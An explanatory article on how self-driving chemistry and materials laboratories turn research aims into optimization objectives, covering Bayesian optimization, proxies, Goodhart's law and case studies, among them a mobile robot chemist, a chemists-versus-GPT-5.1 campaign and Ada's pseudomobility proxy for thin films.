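# Objective specification in self-driving laboratories

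## How a closed-loop laboratory turns an aim into a number

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses experiments, machines run and measure them, and the results guide the next choice. Chemists and materials scientists use such laboratories to look for better catalysts, reaction conditions, battery electrolytes, thin films and nanoparticles. Self-driving laboratories differ from ordinary laboratory automation in who picks the next sample. High-throughput experimentation also uses machines to work through large numbers of samples, but Maffettone, Friederich and colleagues (2023) point out in *What is missing in autonomous discovery* that human experts often design those experiments in full or fix them before the work begins.

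Closed-loop control of experiments is decades old. *Driving school for self-driving labs* (Snapp and Brown, 2023) traces it to self-optimizing chemical reactors, citing a 1978 paper. It is attractive because it reduces the number of experiments needed. *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (Yu, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical materials problem as having 5 to 15 adjustable variables, with each trial taking days to weeks and costing hundreds to thousands of dollars. Seven variables with ten settings each give ten million combinations. Snapp and Brown cite reports that self-driving laboratories needed 10 to 600 times fewer experiments than a regular grid search to reach a given performance.

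A closed-loop laboratory cannot start until somebody decides what counts as a better result. The people running it begin with an aim they can state in words, such as a film that conducts well or a reaction that gives more product with less waste. The software needs an objective, which is one or more numbers to raise, lower or bring to a set value. Torresi and Friederich (2025), in *Multi-stage Bayesian optimisation for dynamic decision-making in self-driving labs*, describe these laboratories as working "toward human-directed goals". They also note that the most widely used algorithm, in its standard form, presupposes a fixed workflow, a clear set of parameters to adjust and at least one objective that the laboratory can measure. If nobody can measure an aim, the people running the laboratory have to replace it with something measurable or leave it out of the loop.

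### The loop

The algorithm in question is Bayesian optimization, which chooses each experiment with a statistical model of the objective that also gives its own uncertainty. One run of the loop, from the first experiment to the stopping point, is a campaign. Wakabayashi and Otsuka (2026), in *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories*, break it into six steps:

1. Prepare some initial experimental data.
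2. Fit a surrogate model, the statistical model that predicts the objective for experiments not yet run.
3. Score the candidate experiments with an acquisition function, a rule that turns the model's prediction and uncertainty into one score for each candidate.
4. Select the candidate with the highest score.
5. Run that experiment and measure the result.
6. Add the result to the data, update the surrogate model and return to step 3.

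*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes much the same cycle, but lists a separate step for translating the chosen experiment into a protocol that the machines can execute.

Wakabayashi and Otsuka illustrate the loop with a simple example, a campaign to grow carbon nanotubes from a hot gas. The software could vary the partial pressures of ethylene and hydrogen, the amount of water vapour, and the temperature. A spectrometer recorded the light scattered from the tubes as they grew. An analysis step turned those spectra into a growth rate, which went back to the software as the objective. Within about 100 guided experiments, the campaign found conditions that gave high growth rates. Because the objective measured only growth rate, a fast-growing batch of defective tubes would score higher than a slower-growing batch of good ones.

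### The surrogate model

The usual surrogate model is a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over curves. Suppose a chemist has measured the yield of a reaction at 60, 80 and 100 °C and wants an estimate for 85 °C. Many smooth curves pass close to the three points. Before any data come in, the distribution covers curves of a given smoothness and scale, and each measurement then makes the curves that miss it less likely. The curves that remain plausible lie close together at 85 °C, which is only five degrees from a measurement, and spread apart at 140 °C, which is 40 degrees from the nearest one. The model's prediction at a given temperature is the average height of the curves there, and its uncertainty is their standard deviation.

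Snapp and Brown give a more practical picture, in which the prediction for an untried experiment is a weighted average of all the past results and a prior belief, and the closest past experiments get the most weight. A formula called the kernel defines how quickly the weight falls with distance, using a length scale for each variable. With one common kernel, the correlation between two results is 0.61 when the experiments are one length scale apart and 0.14 when they are two apart. If the length scale for temperature is 10 °C, a result at 80 °C is strong evidence about 85 °C and almost none about 120 °C.

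The software normally fits the length scales to the data, but people still choose the form of the kernel and the units of the variables, and a careless choice can make the model worse. Wakabayashi and Otsuka give the example of a catalytic experiment with a pressure of 100,000 to 1,000,000 pascals and a mole fraction between 0.1 and 0.2. Unless someone rescales these values, differences in pressure far outweigh differences in mole fraction, and the model hardly distinguishes gas mixtures with quite different compositions.

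Far from any data, the prediction falls back on a baseline, often a constant. A high baseline makes unexplored regions look promising, while a low one keeps the search close to what has already worked. In one campaign on strontium titanate films, the software drew a new baseline at random before each choice to keep the search from settling on the first decent recipe it found. It reached high-quality films of the right composition after only 44 growth runs. Settings like these affect how fast a campaign finds good values of the objective and can determine whether it finds the best ones, but they don't affect whether the objective was worth maximizing.

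### The acquisition function and a worked example

The surrogate model gives a prediction and an uncertainty for each candidate, and the acquisition function weighs one against the other. Choosing a candidate with a high prediction, called exploitation, will probably give a good result. Choosing one with a large uncertainty, called exploration, might give a far better result than predicted, and it also improves the model in a region where it has little data.

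The standard starting point is expected improvement. The improvement of a candidate is the amount by which it beats the best result so far, or zero if it does not beat it. Expected improvement is the average of that quantity over everything the surrogate model predicts might happen, weighted by probability. When the prediction follows a bell curve, the average works out to

EI = (m − b)Φ(z) + sφ(z), with z = (m − b)/s

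Here m is the predicted mean, s its standard deviation and b the best result so far. Φ(z) is the chance that the candidate beats b, given by the area under the standard bell curve to the left of z, and φ(z) is the height of that curve at z. The first term is the predicted gain (or loss) multiplied by the chance of success, and the second raises the score of candidates whose results are more uncertain.

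Suppose a reaction's best yield so far is 70%. The surrogate model predicts a yield of 72% for candidate A, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and 66% for candidate B, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted mean m | 72 | 66 |
| Standard deviation s | 2 | 10 |
| z = (m − 70)/s | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| Φ(z), chance of beating 70% | 0.841 | 0.345 |
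| φ(z) | 0.242 | 0.368 |
| First term, (m − 70)Φ(z) | 1.68 | −1.38 |
| Second term, sφ(z) | 0.48 | 3.68 |
| Expected improvement | 2.17 | 2.30 |

The laboratory runs B. B's most likely yield is four points below the current best, and it has only about a one-in-three chance of setting a new record, but it could beat the current best by a lot. B's expected improvement is only slightly higher than A's. If the model had put B's standard deviation at 9 instead of 10, B's expected improvement would have dropped to 1.94 and the laboratory would have run A. A different acquisition function can also change the choice. Snapp and Brown describe the upper confidence bound as the predicted mean plus a weight times the variance. This rule picks A when the weight is zero and B when the weight is above about 0.06.

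Suppose B requires a hazardous solvent and A a harmless one. The calculation doesn't change, because its three inputs, m, s and b, all refer to yield. The solvent can affect the score only by affecting the yield. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) describes a different rule, which deducts penalties for cost and risk from an experiment's score. If the chemists in the example deducted a hazard penalty of more than 0.14 percentage points from B's expected improvement, the rule would choose A. They would still have to decide how many points of yield a hazard is worth, because the experiments don't measure that.

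### Where people's judgment enters

According to two reviews from 2026, decisions of this kind can matter more than the choice of algorithm. Wakabayashi and Otsuka call defining the objective the first practical step in any real campaign, and "sometimes more important than the choice of the BO [Bayesian optimization] algorithm itself". In *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter*, a survey of work on gels, polymers and similar materials, Chen, Wang and colleagues write that "utility definitions often matter more than small algorithmic choices", and that the same is true of how the possible experiments and the constraints are described.

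Both reviews offer this as practical advice, without a figure, and the survey by Chen and colleagues refers only to "small" differences between search methods. Large differences clearly do matter. In a photocatalysis campaign that Wakabayashi and Otsuka recount, guided search raised the best yield from 71% to 88% after testing 107 of 4,500 possible formulations, whereas random sampling reached 75%. But there is good reason to believe the reviews' narrower claim. Between two competent algorithms, the better one reaches the highest yield in fewer experiments. Changing the objective from yield to yield per dollar changes which experiment is best, so a faster algorithm does not help a laboratory that has the wrong objective.

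Snapp and Brown, drawing on their experience of running such a laboratory, list six settings that the experimenter has to choose. Four are technical: the surrogate model, the acquisition function, the method for maximizing the acquisition function, and the selection of past data for the model. The other two, the range of experiments and the performance metric, express most of what people want from the campaign. Choosing those two involves a longer series of decisions.

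The search space is the set of all experiments that the software may choose. For each variable, someone sets a minimum and a maximum, which Snapp and Brown describe as often "a judgement call based on experimenter intuition". Wakabayashi and Otsuka advise keeping the number of variables as small as is reasonable, because the model learns poorly in many dimensions from few data. The advice is sound, but the campaign cannot optimize a variable that people leave out. It also cannot select a solvent that is missing from the list, which can be a loss or, as with the hazardous solvent above, what the chemists intended. To detect limits that are too narrow, Snapp and Brown recommend plotting the results against each variable during the campaign, and widening the range where possible if the best results cluster at its edge.

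The property that researchers care about may take months to observe, so they measure something quicker. Wakabayashi and Otsuka began their search for durable lithium-metal battery electrolytes with cells that had lithium on both sides. These cells directly test how well lithium survives repeated deposition and stripping, but they are not sold as batteries. The researchers also had to decide how many times to repeat each test, because nominally identical cells lasted for quite different numbers of cycles. They built five cells for each of the five highest-ranked formulations. They then applied what the model had learned to full cells with a practical cathode, where the average capacity left after 100 cycles rose from 58.2% for the initial formulations to 84.0% for the best five of a later round.

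Sometimes people replace the measurement with a computation. Yu and colleagues suggest training a predictive model on existing data and using it in place of experiments that cost too much. They describe AntBO, a system for designing antibodies, in which a simulator called *Absolut!* can supply the binding score. The objective is then a prediction about the molecule, and any errors in the simulator carry over into it.

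Instruments rarely measure the objective directly, so their data must be analyzed to obtain it. An X-ray diffraction pattern becomes a phase purity (the share of the sample that is the intended compound), an optical spectrum becomes a band gap, and a microscope image becomes a particle size. Each conversion depends on choices such as a fitting range, a threshold or a method for removing background. Wakabayashi and Otsuka therefore count the analysis procedure as an essential part of the loop and ask researchers to record it. Reducing data to a number loses even more information in soft matter. Chen and colleagues point out that tests there produce whole curves, images and time series that no single number naturally summarizes. For example, when a gel is stretched repeatedly, the loop might record only its stiffness on the first pull, leaving the software with no data on the fatigue that sets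 in by the hundredth.

Someone also has to decide what number a failed experiment gets. Wakabayashi and Otsuka distinguish a failed synthesis, which gives information about the chemistry, from a failed measurement or a communication error, which only means that another measurement is needed. They warn against recording both kinds of failure as the same missing value. If the software records a detector fault as a yield of zero, the surrogate model will lower its predictions for a region of the search space that may be good.

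**The direction or the set value.** Many objectives simply go up or down: more conductivity, less leakage current. Others have a right value. A display maker wants light of a particular wavelength, and a crystal grower may need a lattice constant that fits the layer below. Wakabayashi and Otsuka turn such a problem into a maximization with

y = −|q − q_target|

where q is the measured quantity and q_target the desired one. If the target is 520 nanometres, a sample that emits at 512 scores −8 and one that emits at 531 scores −11, so the software prefers the sample at 512. The square of the deviation, also with a minus sign, would give −64 and −121 and so punish large misses more heavily. Either way, the formula treats an error of 8 nanometres towards the blue as exactly as bad as an error of 8 towards the red, and people for whom one of these is worse have to write a different formula. There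 is a statistical wrinkle as well. The score can never exceed zero, but an ordinary Gaussian process gives some probability to positive values, and Wakabayashi and Otsuka suggest cutting off that part of the prediction before computing the acquisition function.

Even when the aim is simply to maximize one quantity, researchers still have to choose a scale for it. For a quantity that must lie between 0 and 1, such as an efficiency, Snapp and Brown propose that the model predict arctanh(2y − 1) instead of y. This keeps predictions within the physical range and stretches the scale near the ends. Going from 0.50 to 0.59 adds 0.18 to the transformed score, while going from 0.90 to 0.99 adds 1.20. The transformation preserves the ranking of finished experiments but changes the expected improvements, so the software may choose different experiments.

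The objective can also be to gain knowledge. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* names learning a predictive model, alongside optimization, as a typical purpose of a self-driving laboratory. Wakabayashi and Otsuka describe a study of perovskite oxide catalysts in which the software chose ten new compositions, on top of thirty already measured, to reduce the model's uncertainty across the whole range of candidates. Although the software did not select for activity, the improved model led the researchers to the most active of the forty oxides they tested.

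People seldom judge a material by one property. For a structural material, Snapp and Brown note, strength, stiffness, density, cost and toughness may all matter. Maffettone and colleagues distinguish two main ways of handling several objectives: scalarization, which combines them into one number, and the search for a Pareto front, the set of results that cannot be improved on one objective without doing worse on another. Scalarization requires people to decide how to trade one objective against another before they have seen what results are possible, although they can revise that decision during the campaign. For example, a recent system, *La Agente Óptima* (2026), combined the measured yield of a reaction with a computed greenness score, using weights of 0.8 and 0.2. With a Pareto front, people make the decision at the end, by picking a point on the front.

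A constraint is a condition that an experiment or product must meet, whatever its score. Chen and colleagues mention limits of chemistry and handling (a robot cannot pipette a liquid that is too thick), safety rules that forbid certain compositions, and budgets of material and instrument time. Wakabayashi and Otsuka recommend that known safety limits go into the search space or act as hard constraints before the software scores anything. A penalty would not enforce those limits, because a high enough score can outweigh it. If chemists deduct five points for a hazardous solvent, a reaction that gains six points by using it still comes out ahead. AntBO uses a constraint to keep its search among sequences that resemble antibodies people already know how to develop, since many high-scoring sequences would have an impossible charge or repetitive patterns that nobody could manufacture. If the limits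 of what is feasible are unknown, the software can learn them from failures during the campaign, provided that failures are cheap and harmless.

A campaign's stopping rule affects what its "best result" means. Snapp and Brown observe that most published campaigns run until they have used up their allotted experiments. Yu and colleagues let the loop repeat until it meets the objective or exhausts the resources, while Wakabayashi and Otsuka run it until the objective stops improving or reaches a preset criterion. A campaign that stops when its experiments run out reports the best result among those it tried. One that stops at a performance level someone chose in advance does not show whether better performance was possible.

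### Omitted quantities, poor proxies and misread measurements

When a campaign increases the value of its objective but people are still unhappy with the product, the cause is usually one of three faults, each needing a different fix.

An omitted quantity is something people care about that appears in neither the objective nor the constraints. In the hazardous solvent example, every yield may be correct, and the chemists may well have wanted to raise yield, but they also wanted something they never wrote down. Maffettone and colleagues describe a common instance in molecular design, where software that proposes molecules with tailor-made properties frequently suggests ones whose synthesis is complex or unknown, which rules them out for an automated laboratory. Better instruments do not solve this problem; people have to add the missing quantity as another objective or as a constraint. They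 often notice the omission only when they see a top-scoring result they would refuse to use.

A proxy is a quantity that is easy to measure or compute and stands in for the one people want. A poor proxy represents that quantity in the objective but tracks it badly. Most self-driving laboratories use proxies, and many work well. Wakabayashi and Otsuka report a campaign on gallium oxide, a semiconductor for high-voltage electronics, in which the aim was a film with few defects. The software used the Urbach energy, which describes how gradually a material's absorption of light fades out below its band gap, and which tends to rise with disorder. The researchers then used the recipe it had found to grow films on gallium oxide itself and examined one under an electron microscope, which gave evidence about the crystal that did not depend on the proxy. The atoms were in order, and the film was the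 first single-crystalline film of gallium oxide made by sputtering.

A campaign to grow strontium ruthenate films aimed to maximize the ratio of a film's electrical resistance at high temperature to its resistance at low temperature. A high ratio is a standard sign of a clean metal film. The unusual quantum transport that physicists hoped to see appeared once the ratio passed about 20.

Searching hard for high values of a proxy tends to weaken its correlation with the thing it stands for. This effect is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a work on the theory of artificial agents, distinguishes four mechanisms behind it, two of which apply directly to a laboratory. The milder one arises whenever the correlation is imperfect. Suppose that a quick test measures a sample's true quality plus an independent error, and that quality and error follow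 bell curves of the same width. A sample that scores 10 points above average on the test will, on average, be only 5 points above average in quality. People who know this can allow for it.

A proxy can also fail when the search moves outside the range in which it correlated with the aim. For example, harder coatings might resist wear better until the hardest samples turn brittle and crack. This failure is harder to anticipate because a weak search may never leave that range, so the proxy can look sound in every early test and fail only once the optimizer improves. This concern has begun to shape the design of new systems. *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* starts from the premise that the objectives scientists specify for the grand challenges of science may be only imperfect proxies, and it uses language-model agents to propose new objectives as results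 come in.

When a measurement is misread, the laboratory records the wrong number for the right quantity. For example, an analysis program may assign the peaks in a diffraction pattern to the wrong compound and report a pure sample of something the laboratory never made. Errors in the inputs do similar harm. Wakabayashi and Otsuka note that a heater's set point can differ substantially from the sample's surface temperature, in which case a real result is recorded with the wrong recipe.

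Chance errors matter more in a search than in a single measurement, because the search picks out the highest readings. If a laboratory ran a reaction with a true yield of 70% 100 times, and the measurement error had a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the highest reading would be about 75%. A chemist who reported only that run would overstate the yield by about 5 points. Repeating the best experiment is the defence that takes the least work. Bayesian optimization will sometimes propose such a repeat, unless the researchers have set the software to try only new recipes.

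A misreading, a poor proxy and an omitted quantity can look alike, since in each case the score rises but the product is disappointing. Reanalysing the raw data, or measuring the same property with another instrument, will expose a misreading. It will not expose a poor proxy, because the proxy really is high. Exposing that fault requires measuring the wanted property itself, as the gallium oxide researchers did, but neither check will reveal an omitted quantity.

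*OPERA* (2026), a study of language-model agents that run optical experiments, includes such a check. It withholds a reference measurement from the agent and counts how often the score rises while the reference shows no physical improvement. Few chemistry or materials campaigns have such a reference, so outside readers depend on what the researchers publish. Wakabayashi and Otsuka ask for the definition of the objective, the hard and uncertain constraints, the stopping criterion, the treatment of failures, the raw data, and the procedure for turning the data into scores.

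## A mobile robot chemist that maximized hydrogen production

The simplest objective is a single quantity that an instrument can measure directly. *A mobile robotic chemist* (Burger, Maffettone and colleagues, 2020) describes a search for better photocatalysts, which use light to drive a chemical reaction. The software tried to maximize the amount of hydrogen they produced from water. A robot arm on a wheeled base worked on its own for eight days in a laboratory at the University of Liverpool and completed 688 experiments. The best photocatalyst mixtures were six times as active as the initial ones.

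For each experiment, the robot carried a glass vial between stations that weighed powder into it, pumped in liquids, sealed the cap and shone light on the mixture. A gas chromatograph, which separates a gas sample into its components and measures each one, then recorded how much hydrogen had collected above the liquid. The robot could drive to within about 10 mm of a station, which is not precise enough to place a vial, so it touched a fixed cube at six points to correct its position to within about 0.1 mm. The platform processed 5,201 samples between May and July 2019, and Burger and colleagues attributed only three failures to the robot itself.

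### The ten variables

The search space had ten variables. The ingredients included P10, a light-absorbing polymer; L-cysteine, an amino acid; three dyes; a detergent called sodium dodecyl sulfate (SDS); a polymer that keeps particles suspended; sodium hydroxide; and sodium disilicate. The robot would need more than 300 years to test every recipe, even with five settings for each variable.

The software used Bayesian optimization to choose experiments in batches, which suits a robot that moves samples in racks. Choosing a batch is harder than choosing one experiment because a rule such as expected improvement tends to give its highest scores to a cluster of nearly identical recipes. Running them all at once would reveal little more than running one. A batched search therefore has to include more varied recipes, even if some have lower scores.

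The chemists made most of the chemical decisions before the search began. They chose and synthesized the polymer and listed the additives that seemed worth testing. The software could not add to that list, but it could drop an ingredient by setting its amount to zero, and the search selected helpful components and rejected harmful ones.

### What the hydrogen measurement covered

When a photocatalyst absorbs light, some of its electrons gain energy and leave behind positively charged vacancies called holes. The electrons turn hydrogen ions from the water into hydrogen gas. Something else has to fill the holes, or the electrons fall back into them and the energy is lost. In a device that splits water completely, the water fills the holes and gives off oxygen, which is the harder half of the reaction. In the Liverpool vials, an additive called a sacrificial hole scavenger filled the holes instead,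 and the reaction used it up.

The objective included the amount of hydrogen produced but not the amount of scavenger consumed. If each molecule of the scavenger, L-cysteine, gives up one electron, making a kilogram of hydrogen consumes about 120 kilograms of L-cysteine. Even at a dollar per kilogram, this would add about 120 dollars to the cost of each kilogram of hydrogen. The objective also omitted the catalyst's lifetime, so a mixture that stopped working soon after its test would score as well as one that ran for months if both made the same amount of hydrogen during the test. A high score also did not show that the mixture would work in a practical device, which would have to run for long periods in natural sunlight and collect the gas.

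The chemists openly called the additive sacrificial, and their supplementary information has a section on screening candidates for the role. They also ran kinetic tests, which follow a reaction over time, to check the workflow, but these tests were not part of the objective.

The narrow objective was still reasonable for a first study. The paper mainly claimed that a mobile robot could do a researcher's rounds in an ordinary laboratory, and testing that claim required a quick, uniform measurement. A week-long durability test on each of 688 mixtures would have been impractical. The half of the reaction that the experiments measured is also necessary, since a catalyst that makes little hydrogen when a scavenger supplies the electrons is unlikely to do better when it has to take them from water. The result supports a claim about which mixture makes hydrogen fastest under those conditions, but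 a claim about cheap solar fuel would need other measurements.

### How researchers grade a campaign

The sixfold gain depends on the starting mixtures as well as the search. If the chemists had begun with mixtures half as active, the same final recipe would have counted as a twelvefold gain. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two measures that avoid this dependence on the starting point by comparing the guided campaign with a reference campaign on the same problem, usually one that picks experiments at random.

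The acceleration factor is the number of experiments the reference campaign needs to reach a chosen level of performance, divided by the number the guided campaign needs. The enhancement factor is the guided campaign's best result after a given number of experiments, divided by the reference campaign's best result after the same number. Suppose two hydrogen campaigns produced the following best results, each first reached at the experiment shown.

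| Experiments run | Best so far, guided (µmol/h) | Best so far, random (µmol/h) | Enhancement factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 5 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 12 | 7 | 1.7 |
| 40 | 18 | 9 | 2.0 |
| 80 | 20 | 12 | 1.7 |

The guided campaign reached 12 micromoles per hour at experiment 20 and the random one at experiment 80, so the acceleration factor for that level is 4. The enhancement factor rises to 2.0 and then falls, because the guided campaign nears the maximum rate while the random one keeps improving.

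In their review of published benchmarks, Adesiji and colleagues found a median acceleration factor of 6. Enhancement factors varied by more than two orders of magnitude but consistently peaked at 10 to 20 experiments per variable, or 100 to 200 experiments for a ten-variable search. Much of the variation comes from differences between the problems. After ten random experiments, the best result has an even chance of being in the top 7% of the search space, and after a hundred, in the top 0.7%. If most recipes make almost no hydrogen and a few make a lot, random search does badly at first, and a guided search looks far better by comparison. No algorithm can achieve a high enhancement factor when most recipes are nearly as good as the best one.

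Of 111 studies that Adesiji and colleagues found by searching for the term "self-driving lab", only 40% directly benchmarked performance. The most informative benchmarks use physical experiments for both the guided search and the method it is compared with, such as random sampling, but this takes extra laboratory time. In one such test, on copper antimony sulfides for producing hydrogen, the guided search found a composition 2.3 times as active as the one random sampling found. Burger and colleagues saved laboratory time by benchmarking their search on virtual experiments.

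Both factors measure performance on the chosen objective, whether or not that objective is worthwhile. A campaign that reached a worthless target in a sixth of the usual number of experiments would still have an acceleration factor of 6. If the chemists had scored each vial by its hydrogen output divided by the cost of its ingredients, the same vials would have produced different best-so-far curves and probably different factors.

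The enhancement factor also depends on the scale of the objective. For example, a campaign might score each sample by minus its distance from a target wavelength. If the guided campaign gets within 2 nanometres and the random one within 8, the scores are −2 and −8. The enhancement factor is then 0.25, which would normally mean that the guided campaign had done worse. The acceleration factor avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the results.

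Broader schemes for grading these laboratories have the same limit. North Carolina State University's *Do AI-driven Chemistry Labs Actually Work?* summarizes a 2024 proposal by Amanda Volk and Milad Abolhasani for seven metrics that researchers would report with every self-driving laboratory:

- degree of autonomy
- operational lifetime without intervention
- throughput
- experimental precision
- material used per experiment
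- accessible parameter space
- optimization efficiency, measured against a baseline such as random sampling

These seven metrics would have helped readers compare the Liverpool robot with other systems. Material usage is the closest to the scavenger question, but it covers what the laboratory consumes in testing a recipe, not what the recipe would consume in use. None of the metrics assesses how well the objective fits the aim.

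### Chemists against a language model

Hydrogen production has since become a test problem for new search methods. In *Can we automate scientific reasoning in closed-loop experiments using large language models?*, Cissé, Cooper and colleagues (2026) used a ten-variable version to compare five language models as optimizers. According to *La Agente Óptima*, their hybrids of language models and Bayesian optimization beat Bayesian optimization alone, and in some settings a language model alone matched or beat the hybrids.

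In July 2026 the Liverpool group posted a preprint, *Large language models do not replace chemists in a closed-loop catalysis experiment*, on a larger problem. Yeow, Xiao and colleagues ran physical experiments and used a team of chemists as the reference. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1 a list of 25 ingredients: four nanoCOFs (tiny particles of a porous organic material that absorbs light), twelve inorganic powders, a platinum salt, three sacrificial additives, three substances that affect how particles disperse, an acid and a base. The objective was again a single measured number, the micromoles of hydrogen in the vial after illumination.

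The chemists also constrained the recipes. Each could contain at most 5 mL of liquid, 10 mg of solids and ten ingredients, needed at least one light absorber, and could not include both the acid and the base. These rules kept the recipes practical for the robot and chemically sensible. No rule or penalty covered price or toxicity, so a milligram of toxic vanadium pentoxide counted the same as a milligram of iron oxide.

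The model directed the first 20 batches of 16 vials, with an hour of light for each vial. Then the chemists saw in the raw chromatograms that the hydrogen peaks of the best samples had begun to split, a sign that the detector was saturated. Its readings were unreliable above about 60 micromoles per hour, so the campaign may have understated its best results. The model received only the area of each peak, so it could not detect the splitting. The chemists cut the illumination to 15 minutes and had the model direct three batches to retest good recipes under the new conditions.

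From that shared starting point, the chemists and the model each had 160 more experiments, in ten batches. The chemists tested 88 distinct recipes, compared with 75 and 64 in two runs of the model, and used the rest of their experiments for repeats. Their last batch only repeated their three leading recipes, to guard against lucky readings. The group then made the best recipe from each campaign 15 more times.

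| Campaign | Average hydrogen (µmol/h) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Chemists | 126 | 8 |
| Language model, first run | 117 | 17 |
| Language model, second run | 103 | 15 |

The chemists' lead over the second run is more than five times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Their lead over the first run is less than twice its standard error, so it is much less certain. The comparison also covers only one team of chemists, who knew this kind of chemistry well, and one language model. The chemists logged 34.65 person-hours reviewing data and planning, while *La Agente Óptima* gives the model's reasoning time as about one hour. A laboratory that included staff time in its objective might prefer the model's result.

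Yeow and colleagues also read the model's reasoning and found mistakes that the hydrogen figures alone did not reveal. The model treated the platinum salt as pure platinum, although platinum makes up only about 40% of the salt's mass, and so added less platinum than planned. One batch exactly repeated the previous one. In another summary, the model described small changes in the detergent as having almost no effect, although halving it had cut hydrogen production by almost half. Late in the first run, the model mistakenly went back to 0.5 mL of platinum solution instead of the 1.25 mL in its best recipe, which affected all the remaining batches. These mistakes came from how the model interpreted each vial's recorded result or planned the next vials, not from the objective.

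The chemists had also influenced the model's search by supplying ten files of background material. When the group restarted the model 20 times with the files, it proposed the detergent SDS in its first batch 14 times. Without the files, it did so only 4 times. SDS later appeared in the leading recipes. After the campaign, the chemists tried two other detergents of the same type in the best early recipe, and one of them, ammonium lauryl sulfate, gave 108 micromoles per hour, compared with 93 for SDS. Neither the chemists nor the model could have found this during the campaign, because ammonium lauryl sulfate was not among the 25 ingredients.

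The objective left out much the same things as in 2020. Yeow and colleagues describe the reaction as a "half-reaction", and their leading recipes relied on ascorbic acid (vitamin C) as the sacrificial additive. Each of the chemists' three leading recipes contained 2 mL of half-molar ascorbic acid solution, or 1,000 micromoles of the acid. If each molecule supplies the two electrons needed for one molecule of hydrogen, a vial making 126 micromoles of hydrogen per hour would use up its ascorbic acid in about eight hours. A 15-minute test consumes only about 3% of it, so the loss barely affects the measurement.

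The objective did not account for the cost of platinum, which is expensive. The best early recipe made 93 micromoles of hydrogen per hour with 0.5 mL of platinum solution. The chemists' three leading recipes used 1.5 to 2 mL, and the best recipe of their campaign made 126 micromoles per hour, about a third more hydrogen for at least three times the platinum. The early recipe would have scored much higher than the later one if the objective had been hydrogen per unit of platinum.

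## Thin films: a stand-in for mobility, then a trade-off curve

The Liverpool robot could measure its objective in minutes with an instrument. Ada, a self-driving laboratory at the University of British Columbia, had to use a proxy in its first campaign, which sought to improve semiconductor films for solar cells. Its second campaign, on palladium films, had two conflicting objectives.

### A proxy for hole mobility

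MacLeod, Parlane and colleagues (2019), in *Self-driving laboratory for accelerated discovery of thin-film materials*, wanted to raise the hole mobility of spiro-OMeTAD, an organic semiconductor. Hole mobility is the speed at which holes drift in a given electric field. In a perovskite solar cell, a thin layer of spiro-OMeTAD carries holes from the light absorber to an electrode.

Measuring mobility usually requires building a device with several layers. For example, *Plasma-Exposure-Induced Mobility Enhancement of LiTFSI-Doped Spiro-OMeTAD Hole Transport Layer* reports that seven seconds in an oxygen plasma raised mobility about sixteenfold, based on the current at different voltages in devices that let only holes through. A common form of this test is also hard to apply to films that contain a dopant, an additive that creates holes, according to *Analytical Description of Mixed Ohmic and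 Space-Charge-Limited Conduction in Single-Carrier Devices* (Röhr and MacKenzie, 2020). Ada made and measured a film about every 20 minutes, which left no time to build devices.

The researchers started instead from the standard formula for conductivity,

σ = eρμ

where e is the charge of one hole, ρ the number of holes per unit volume and μ their mobility. Dividing conductivity by the density of holes therefore gives the mobility, apart from a constant. Ada estimated that ratio in four steps:

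1. A probe with four pins passed a small current through the film and measured the voltage. This gave the film's conductance, which is proportional to its conductivity times its thickness.
2. A spectrometer measured how much light the film transmitted and reflected, and software worked out its absorbance at a wavelength of 500 nanometres. Spiro-OMeTAD molecules that have lost an electron absorb this light, so the absorbance is proportional to the density of holes times the thickness.
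3. The software divided the conductance by the absorbance, which cancelled the thickness.
4. It averaged the ratio over seven positions on the film and passed the average to the optimization algorithm.

MacLeod and colleagues called this ratio "pseudomobility". They divided by the number of holes because, if the objective had been conductivity, the software could have raised it simply by adding dopant. Too much dopant can make it harder for holes to enter the layer from the absorber.

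The table gives invented readings for one film and four altered versions of it.

| Film | Conductance | Absorbance | Pseudomobility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.0 | 0.20 | 20 |
| Twice as thick | 8.0 | 0.40 | 20 |
| 50% more holes | 6.0 | 0.30 | 20 |
| Holes 25% more mobile | 5.0 | 0.20 | 25 |
| Each hole absorbs 20% less light | 4.0 | 0.16 | 25 |

The proxy correctly rises with mobility and stays the same when only the thickness or the number of holes changes. But it rises just as much in the last row, where the mobility has not changed. The formula relies on every hole absorbing the same amount of light in every film, but the recipes differ in dopant and heating, either of which might alter the absorption. Absorbance also stops being a reliable measure of the number of holes when molecules lose a second electron. To limit this problem, MacLeod and colleagues allowed at most one dopant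 molecule per molecule of spiro-OMeTAD.

Films with little dopant are vulnerable to a simpler error, because their absorbance is so small that a slight mismeasurement has a large effect on the ratio. If the true absorbance is 0.05 and the spectrometer reads 0.04, pseudomobility rises by 25%. The calculation also counts the whole current as hole current, so any ionic current would raise pseudomobility too.

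### What the first campaign found

The software varied the amount of a cobalt dopant and the time each film spent in hot air. The researchers ran the campaign twice, with 35 samples and under 30 hours each time. Both runs produced the same maximum pseudomobility with the same recipe, about 0.4 dopant molecules per molecule of spiro-OMeTAD and 75 seconds of heating.

The agreement shows that the search and the measurements were repeatable. It is weaker evidence that the proxy is valid, because both runs would have reached the same wrong recipe if the dopant changed how strongly each hole absorbs light. MacLeod and colleagues argued from theory that pseudomobility is proportional to mobility, and cited a supplementary figure in support. They left complete multilayer devices for the next stage of development. Measuring mobility in devices made from the best film and from several mediocre ones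 would test whether the proxy ranks films correctly.

The second run also showed that the proxy can fall when mobility has not. The software first concentrated on films with a lot of dopant and more than 200 seconds of heating, and it found the better recipe only later. To find out why this second peak existed, the researchers looked at photographs of the films. Heating had made films with intermediate amounts of dopant pull apart on the glass, a process called dewetting, while films with more dopant stayed intact. Gaps in a film block the current even if holes move just as easily through the remaining material. The error was useful here, since a broken film is undesirable in a solar cell. But the photographs were not part of the objective, and the software could not distinguish a broken film from one with low mobility.

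### Palladium films with two objectives

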